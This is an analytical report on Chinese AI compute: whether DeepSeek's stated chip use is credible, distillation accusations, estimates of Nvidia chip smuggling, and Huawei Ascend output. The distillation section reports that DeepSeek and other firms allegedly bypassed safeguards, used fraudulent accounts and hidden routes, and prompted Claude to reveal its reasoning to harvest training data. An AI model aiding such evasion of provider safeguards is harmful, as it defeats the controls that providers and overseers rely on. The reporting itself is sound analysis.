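Even if 2,048 chips were enough to train V3, DeepSeek may have owned many more. The training run would have taken a little over two days on 50,000 H800s. A company that divides its chips among research, customers and trading could easily have that many and use only a small share for V3. The declared cluster and the high outside estimates are therefore compatible, although commentators often treated the estimates as proof that DeepSeek had lied about the cluster.

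| Who | Claim | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s | None |
| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | Access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | Their own estimate, offered as a belief |
| House China committee, April 2025 | Over 60,000 Nvidia chips, possibly obtained by evading controls | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
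| State Department official, to Reuters, June 2025 | "Large volumes" of H100s | None |
| Trump administration official, to Reuters, February 2026 | A new model trained on banned Blackwell chips | None |
| Nvidia, 2025 | H800s, delivered before the ban | Its own statement |
| DeepSeek, 2024 and 2025 | 2,048 H800s for V3, 512 for R1, and some A100s | Its papers, which fit the calculations above |

Wang's figure was for H100s alone, while SemiAnalysis's covered the whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and the H20. Nvidia designed those two chips to comply with the export rules of the time, but an H100 in China would almost certainly have broken American rules. If SemiAnalysis's 50,000 included 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, the other 30,000 were presumably H20s. Patel and colleagues said that 50,000 Hoppers were "not the same as 50,000 H100", and they attributed the size of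 DeepSeek's stock mainly to slow export controls. On their count, DeepSeek had one-fifth as many H100s as Wang claimed. Even those may have been lawful if they were in rented data centres abroad, since Patel and colleagues wrote only that DeepSeek had "access" to them.

Some public evidence supports a stock of tens of thousands of chips. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls, and Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek boasted in job adverts of access to tens of thousands of chips. The spending estimate is harder to support. According to CyberScoop, the House committee found that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek, about a quarter of what SemiAnalysis thought the servers cost. High-Flyer may have paid the rest from its own budget, because the two companies share chips, but nobody has published accounts that show this.

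The committee's figure of 60,000 chips appears to rest entirely on SemiAnalysis's estimate. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) names SemiAnalysis as the source, and 50,000 Hoppers plus the 10,000 older A100s make 60,000. If the committee added those two numbers, a sixth of its total were chips that High-Flyer had bought legally.

Claims about DeepSeek's chips grew firmer with each repetition. SemiAnalysis wrote "we believe". *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, said DeepSeek "reportedly" had over 60,000 chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting around export controls. By January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, was telling the commerce secretary as fact that DeepSeek ran on restricted Nvidia chips, citing the 2025 report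 (House Select Committee on China (2026)). That claim is easier to defend because "restricted" covers both smuggled H100s and H800s that DeepSeek bought before the ban.

Moolenaar's letter also drew on documents that Nvidia had given the committee. He quoted internal Nvidia reporting that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". He also cited a phrase about the "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" to argue that Nvidia's engineers had made V3's efficiency possible. Both quotations come word for word from the summary of DeepSeek's own report, so they don't independently confirm the training figure. Nvidia's staff may well have helped, but the quotations are not evidence that they did.

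In April 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had also written to Nvidia that DeepSeek's ability to build cutting-edge models pointed to loopholes in the controls, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations consultancy. But the calculations above show that a company could have built V3 with 2,048 lawfully bought H800s, so the model's quality is not evidence of smuggling. The controls did have a loophole, because they allowed sales of the H800 to China for a year.

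The two officials who spoke to Reuters may have had better evidence than anyone else in the table, but the one who made the Blackwell claim would not say how the government knew. Outsiders can't verify either official's claim, though they can check whether it conflicts with known facts. The Blackwell claim is consistent with those facts because it concerned a model DeepSeek had not yet released. The company could have trained V3 on legal chips in 2024 and a successor on illegal ones later. The H100 claim is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's position. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions took effect. This is very little evidence about other chips, since Nvidia can check its own sales but not what a reseller later passed on. In its reply to the House committee, Nvidia said more generally that it followed the government's directions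 "to the letter".

DeepSeek has barely replied. The company and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely withdrew from public view after January 2025, so its technical papers are the closest it has come to an answer. Before the controversy began, Liang said in an interview translated in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. He would have had less reason to complain if DeepSeek had easy access to smuggled H100s, though he might also have complained to hide that access.

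### Who accused DeepSeek of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one thousands of questions, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers. The technique is common and generally legal, and companies often use it on their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' output to build competing models.

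OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). Public versions of its allegation differed in certainty. According to the summary in HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the House committee's April 2025 report called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. CTech reported that the committee relied on testimony from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. The committee's press release left out "highly likely" and said that DeepSeek had trained on material "unlawfully obtained" from American models. A year later Mahmood, a policy analyst, testified to the same committee that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, citing DeepSeek's own account of using outside data.

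In the supplement to the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The denial covers only pre-training and leaves open what DeepSeek did at other stages.

The design of R1-Zero is better evidence against wholesale copying. DeepSeek gave the model questions with checkable answers, rewarded it for answering correctly in the required format, and showed it no worked solutions at this stage. Its score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If DeepSeek described the method honestly, the improvement came from trial and error. Text from American models may still have given V3 a head start, since DeepSeek says V3's training data contained a lot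 of written-out reasoning.

OpenAI made more specific claims in a February 2026 memo to the House committee. According to The News, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Just Security reports that OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

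| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |

Anthropic said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests, and that the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be odd for an ordinary customer but useful for training a reasoning model. Anthropic said the data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It identified MiniMax from request data and infrastructure clues, then checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its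 traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This is fairly strong evidence that the three companies collected Claude's answers on purpose. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, but OpenAI described similar behaviour by DeepSeek on OpenAI's systems. Neither disclosure proves that DeepSeek copied OpenAI to make R1. Anthropic's disclosure is about Claude rather than OpenAI's models, and it gives no dates for DeepSeek's campaign.

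### Whether copying explains Chinese progress

In September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees such distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also quotes two people familiar with Chinese developers. They disagree with the official and call distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

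Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found researchers openly describing distillation. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers later used OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These cases are beyond dispute because the researchers published the work themselves. But most involve adding a particular skill to an existing model, often a small one, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

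The amounts of text also suggest that distillation played a limited role. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged a generous 10,000 tokens each, they came to 1.5 billion tokens, a ten-thousandth of the text used to pre-train V3. They could still have mattered in post-training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. DeepSeek started R1's training with only thousands of examples of reasoning. Distillation could therefore have saved Chinese companies much of the work of finding out what good answers look like, but it could not have replaced long and expensive pre-training. It also doesn't explain V3's low cost, which came from the model's design.

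MiniMax made nearly four times as many requests to Claude as Moonshot did, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 led American commentators to talk of a gap of weeks. This also suggests that copying was not the main cause of progress, since the heaviest copier might otherwise be expected to do best. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted only the requests it detected on its own service, and some requests are far more useful than others.

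Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). The Chinese companies offer those models for anyone to use, so this differs from using fraudulent accounts.

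To show that distillation was the main reason for Chinese progress, someone would have to train the same model with and without the outputs of American models and compare the results. Chinese developers could do this but have no incentive to publish it. American companies can count the requests they detect, but they can't see how well a rival's model would have performed without those outputs.

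## How many Nvidia chips were smuggled into China

Whether DeepSeek trained on contraband chips is part of the larger question of how many restricted Nvidia chips smugglers have brought into China. Nvidia's sales records don't show the total, so analysts have relied on models, three of which are public. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 in their report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. In the spring of 2026 the analyst Aqib Zakaria extended their estimate to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The most detailed model, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), followed at the end of April.

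| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

All three count chips that physically reached mainland China. They leave out the dies that TSMC made for Huawei and the chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which is generally legal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half.

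### The forecast of 2023

In October 2023, the month BIS restricted the H800, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. CNAS expected smuggling to grow for three reasons. China would want AI chips more as AI became more powerful. Legal chips would fall further behind the best chips, which kept improving while the legal limit on performance stayed fixed. Nvidia would also be making far more chips, which meant more opportunities to divert them.

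Smuggling grew quickly. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen said industry sources had told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He knew of no public evidence of smuggling on that scale before October 2023.

The forecast was too low on quantity. Grunewald and Fist recall giving a 50% chance in 2023 that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median for that year is 11 times as high. Both figures are their own estimates, so the comparison shows how far they changed their minds but can't measure their error. Epoch AI also raised its estimate. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which looked ahead to the second half of 2025, put the number of smuggled chips in the "tens of thousands". By April 2026 Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for 2024 alone.

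In its 2023 paper, CNAS estimated that smugglers might, in the best case for them, divert about 4% of the world's AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but CNAS's extreme case is now close to a middle estimate.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

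Part of the trade is visible from outside, because selling these chips is legal within China and the sellers advertise. Grunewald and Fist started from a Wall Street Journal report of July 2024, which counted about 70 distributors and verified 25 of them. They allowed for 38 to 150. They assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average, or 204 to 12,000 a year. On a multiplicative scale, the middles of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips:

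75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips a year

They also estimated a 20% chance that smugglers were using a second route at the same time, in which cloud companies in other Asian countries buy chips in bulk and pass some of them on. This possibility probably accounts for most of the difference between 117,000 and their median of 140,000.

The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips per seller. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 70 sellers would move 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published estimate. The other nine-tenths depends on assuming that some sellers are far bigger than the typical one. In 2024 reporters heard of single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, which gives that assumption some support.

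As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 57 listings for banned servers, with an average stock of 1,200 chips where the seller gave a figure, and 75 listings for single cards, with an average of 400:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

They called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some of the listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same server.

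Better evidence of big sellers came in July 2025, when the Financial Times estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips in three months, based on contracts and people who knew about the deals (*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*). Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents. One seller accounted for almost $400 million, or about 9,600 chips at the same average price. A handful of sellers that size would sell more than all the small ones combined. However, the three months were unusual because the United States had just banned the H20 and Chinese buyers were looking for replacements.

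For 2024, Epoch AI kept CNAS's ranges. For 2025, it widened the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, since fewer reporters had counted them, and raised the ceiling on sales during the H20 ban. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through sellers reporters could find, while the rest went to buyers who arranged their own supply. Dividing 117,000 by 0.82 gives 143,000 chips a year, or 286,000 over two years. Epoch AI's simulation gives a much higher median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A few very large sellers can raise the total, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips are Blackwells, which count for roughly 2.5 H100s each.

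Chinese procurement records give stronger evidence, but of much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

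This evidence comes from official documents and trade records, not from what brokers tell reporters. But some of the chips may have entered China legally. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* cites a state institute's order for four A100s, which anyone in China could import until October 2022, and a university tender for two A800s, which were legal for a year after that. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They show that restricted chips reach state institutions, but give almost no indication of whether the total is 100,000 or a million.

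### Dividing known cases by a detection rate

Epoch AI's other method counts chips where they leave the legitimate supply chain, outside China. It listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists had made public, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Failed attempts can be large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged plan to buy 750 servers for $170 million, which one company's compliance checks stopped. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

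Three adjustments turn the list into an estimate. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, some diverted chips never reach China, and some smuggling never comes to light:

total = alleged chips × share accurate × share arriving ÷ share detected

Epoch AI puts accuracy at 80%. It estimates arrivals case by case, so the 60% used in the following illustration is an assumed figure. (The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for the two largest cases would imply about two-thirds.)

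282,000 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 135,000 H100e

The total then depends on how much of the smuggling the list has caught.

| Share of smuggling detected | Illustrative total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 169,000 |
| 60% | 226,000 |
| 25% | 541,000 |
| 10% | 1.35 million |

Epoch AI's own simulation gives a similar result, with a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It uses a median detection rate of about 25%. The main text gives the 90% range for that rate as 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. Using 60% instead of 80% as the upper limit changes only the lowest total in the illustration, raising it from 169,000 to 226,000.

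No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate on studies of other crimes, which put detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better guides than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud, and because catching repeat offenders also exposes their earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and spent about $55 million a year on enforcement. An agency that small could easily miss more than three-quarters of the trade.

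### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, accounts for 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, accounts for 111,000.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two other men with conspiring to divert the company's servers. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They have not said how much of the rest went there, but they allege in the indictment that most of what the Southeast Asian company ordered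 did.

The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Gerut notes that prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. A broker in the case has admitted breaking export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The servers' power needs also give reason to doubt that the buyer kept them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites press reports identifying the buyer as a Bangkok firm and says that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

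The evidence that Megaspeed smuggled chips is weaker. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. The missing chips may be in China or in warehouses that Nvidia didn't visit.

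Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

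How much one accepts of these two cases makes a large difference to the list:

| What the list includes | H100e |
|---|---|
| Every case, as Epoch AI counts it | 282,000 |
| Everything except Megaspeed | 171,000 |
| No Megaspeed, and only the $510 million of Supermicro servers | About 59,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation allows for much of this doubt. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. If Nvidia did find all the missing chips, the middle figure in the illustration falls from 541,000 to 328,000.

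The two cases may also overlap. In April Epoch AI thought Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer were different companies with different suppliers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges that a Chinese electronics executive had conspired with two of the Supermicro defendants. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says they diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer may still be separate companies, but Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice.

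A newer allegation points the other way. The Information, a technology news site, reported in the autumn of 2026 that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Its sources were two people who know the executive. Grunewald notes that some of these chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought. If none of them were on Epoch AI's list, and all had arrived by the end of 2025, the 157,000 chips on the list would be at most 40% of the total:

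157,000 ÷ (157,000 + 240,000) ≈ 40%

That would rule out the highest detection rates Epoch AI considered, and therefore its lowest estimates of the total. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence for such a large figure, but cases discovered after a list is finished are among the few clues to how much the list missed.

### Averaging the two routes

Every smuggled chip is diverted from the supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so Epoch AI's two methods of estimation should give the same number. Their medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close given how wide the ranges are. Epoch AI combines the two estimates by drawing a random value from each, taking a weighted average, and repeating this many times. It gives more weight to the diversion method, which is based on specific cases.

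This has an odd effect. Halfway between the two medians is 615,000, and extra weight on the lower one should pull the answer below that, yet the combined median is 660,000. A small example shows why. Suppose each route had three equally likely answers: 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million. The median of each would be 500,000. There are nine ways to pair an answer from one route with an answer from the other, and their averages, in thousands, are

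300, 400, 400, 500, **650**, 650, 750, 750, 1,000

The median has risen to 650,000, although neither route has changed. High values are further from the middle than low ones, so they raise many of the averages that include them. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect. Because of it, perhaps 50,000 or more of the 660,000 come from the way Epoch AI combined the routes.

Averaging also narrows the range. In the example, each route has a one-in-three chance of 1 million, but the average reaches 1 million only one time in nine. The narrowing is justified if the errors in the two routes are independent. But five of the cases on Epoch AI's list are used in both routes, and the model's two biggest pieces of evidence may partly describe the same servers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that mark-up, the $510 million of Supermicro servers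 would have sold for $765 million to $1.02 billion. The Financial Times's figure for the same spring and early summer was just over $1 billion, and its reporters repeatedly came across Supermicro products.

### How far the three estimates support one another

The overlap between the three organisations' ranges is weak confirmation because their estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and modelled 2025 in a similar way. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their sales from CNAS. All three draw on the same handful of press investigations, including the Wall Street Journal's count of distributors. Epoch AI also thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for comments on its draft. None of this is improper, and the organisations are open about it, but if CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller sells, much of that error is also in the other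 two estimates.

A single news story can also shift these estimates together. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro charges. Afterwards he raised the lower end of his assumptions, and the median rose to 312,000. The same case accounts for half of Epoch AI's list.

Where the estimates differ, the difference is partly about which chips the smugglers carried:

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
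|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e per chip, 2025 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Epoch AI assumes more Blackwells in 2025, which fits the Supermicro charges and the Financial Times's finding that the Blackwell B200 was widely available. Converting chip counts into H100 equivalents caused a smaller discrepancy. Zakaria counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, but about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older A100s, and Epoch AI calculates that the 140,000 chips had the combined power of 103,000 H100s.

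In ChinaTalk, a second analyst, Nick Corvino, independently estimated China's total computing power from what its AI models would need, and reached nearly the same answer as Zakaria's count of chips, about 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is weak evidence about smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only 452,000 of Zakaria's total. If the true figure for smuggled chips were half that, the total would fall by 8%, far less than the error in either method.

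Later totals may not be independent either. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its dataset on who owns the world's AI chips the day after it published its smuggling estimate (*Changelog*, 2026). Anyone who now uses that dataset to measure China's computing power is also using the estimate.

### What Nvidia said

For years Huang said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted. Like Raimondo's remark about 7nm chips, this was a claim about evidence, but it was harder to defend. When he repeated it in May 2025, several news organisations had already interviewed sellers in China, and Singapore had charged three people with misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million of servers. If the Supermicro indictment is right, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had also gone to China within the previous month.

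Nvidia inspects some buyers, but an inspection shows only where the chips are that day. One reported order of 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia required a site visit. According to the account Grunewald and Fist summarise, the chips left for China some weeks after they arrived, so an inspector could have honestly reported that everything was in place.

Nvidia also had reasons not to look too hard for smuggling. It had been paid for the chips, and it was asking Washington for permission to sell more to China, which widespread smuggling would have made harder to get. But Grunewald and Fist also quote Nvidia's argument that illicit trade is a burden on its business because it could lead BIS to restrict sales to other countries.

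Nvidia has a stronger argument about how useful smuggled chips are. It told the Financial Times that building data centres from them was a "losing proposition", and it refuses to service or support such systems. Zakaria accepts that outsiders do not know how well smuggled chips work in large clusters. Estimates in H100e count every chip in full, whether or not it is running. But buyers were paying well above the normal price, so they evidently expected to get a lot of use out of the chips.

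Huang has since acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee. *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Meeks said this after Huang spoke to two House committees under oath and behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. In a written statement, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. Both statements could be true, because other buyers could have diverted them, but neither includes a number.

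### Measuring the leak directly

CNAS proposed a much better method in 2023. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a stock of S, each randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − N/S of being where it should be. To be confident to degree p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS would need

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S) inspections

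If 10,000 out of 1 million chips had been smuggled, 229 random inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If one chip in 20 had been smuggled, 45 inspections would be enough. A few thousand inspections would also show roughly what share of chips was missing, without guessing the detection rate or the average broker's sales.

The inspections would have to be hard to fool. The Supermicro defendants allegedly set out thousands of replica servers for auditors, and some of the replicas later appeared at a warehouse that the Commerce Department was coming to inspect. CNAS had suggested that owners mail a chip selected for inspection to a nearby American trade office at short notice, where staff could check its identity. It estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. By comparison, 400 smuggled H100s would cost $20 million at the $50,000 each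 that one Chinese buyer reportedly paid. In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist were still recommending that BIS require owners to report when controlled chips moved or changed hands.

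## How many Ascend AI chips Huawei makes

Chinese companies that can't get Nvidia chips, legally or from smugglers, mostly turn to Huawei. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce its Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000". The research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, roughly four times as many. Kessler's lower figure made his own bureau's controls look effective, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because he was describing production capacity and many of the chips Huawei shipped that year contained silicon from Taiwan.

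### The estimates for 2025

Two much higher figures were already in print when Kessler testified. TechNode had reported the Japanese bank Mizuho's forecast of 700,000. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China’s Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascends during the year. In September, SemiAnalysis published the most detailed estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

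Two more estimates came from people arguing over whether Nvidia should sell to China. In 2025, Nvidia gave the US government a report on Huawei, which The Wire China later reviewed. Chris McGuire, a former official who helped design the chip controls and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), published his own scenarios that December. IDC's count became public in April 2026, when Reuters reported on data it had seen. Khaleej Times carried the story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

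| Who | When | Figure for 2025 | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | By early June 2025 | Over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Shipments of all 910 models |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Early June 2025 | About 200,000 | China's output of advanced chips |
| Kessler, BIS | 12 June 2025 | At or below 200,000 | Huawei's Ascend production capacity |
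| Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments: 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 older models |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | Half 910Bs, half 910Cs |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Sales |
| McGuire, CFR | December 2025 | 400,000 (median), 800,000 ("aggressive") | 910Cs |
| IDC | April 2026 | 812,000 | Shipments in China |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Production |

Most of the figures in the table fall between 700,000 and 812,000, but they are not all independent. Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei and preferred SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs because it was much more detailed, which is why its total of 800,000 is close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. Nvidia also cited other analysts (SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and CSIS) and did no modelling of its own. Its range for 2024, 200,000 to 450,000 chips, matches the range of published 910B estimates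 that Epoch AI lists for that year, with the Financial Times at the low end and SemiAnalysis and Bernstein at the high end.

IDC is the most likely to have separate evidence. Its figure of about 116,000 cards for Cambricon, a smaller, publicly traded Chinese chip designer, is close to the 117,436 units sold that Cambricon reported in its annual report, although IDC may simply have used that report. IDC also has Nvidia shipping 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, but the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the spring, before the ban, comes to only about 400,000 chips. Adding the 280,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in still leaves well over a million cards unexplained. IDC is presumably counting many weaker Nvidia cards. If it counts Huawei's cards the same way, some of the 812,000 it attributes to Huawei may be weaker products that SemiAnalysis leaves out.

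The mix of models also affects computing power, because a 910C contains two logic dies and a 910B contains one. SemiAnalysis's chip total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it includes far more 910Cs, so at Epoch AI's conversion rates it represents about 40% more computing power.

None of these problems is big enough to make 200,000 a plausible count of the chips Huawei shipped. Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark".

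### What Lutnick and Kessler said

Lutnick gave the figure first, about a week before Kessler. According to TrendForce's summary of a Bloomberg report, he said that China could make only around 200,000 advanced chips, of the kind used in AI training or smartphones. If he did include smartphone chips, he was badly wrong, since Huawei sold nearly 49 million phones in 2024 and most of them probably ran on SMIC's 7nm chips. But a reporter may have added the mention of smartphones.

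At Kessler's hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether Lutnick's 200,000 was the government's formal figure, and whether it covered Huawei's AI chips or all of China's, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Kessler replied with the sentence about Huawei's Ascend capacity and added that most or all of the chips would go to companies within China.

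His answer gave only an upper limit. Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) reported it as a limit, "no more than 200,000", but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as a forecast that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000". By December, McGuire was describing the figure as the Commerce Department's estimate for all of China's AI chips, although Huizenga had tried to clear up whether it covered Huawei alone or the whole country. By IDC's count, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, so the figure would have been even further off as an estimate for all of China.

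Kessler warned the subcommittee against taking too much comfort from the number, and said China was catching up quickly. Two days earlier, Chinese state media had quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's achievements.

### The dies from Taiwan

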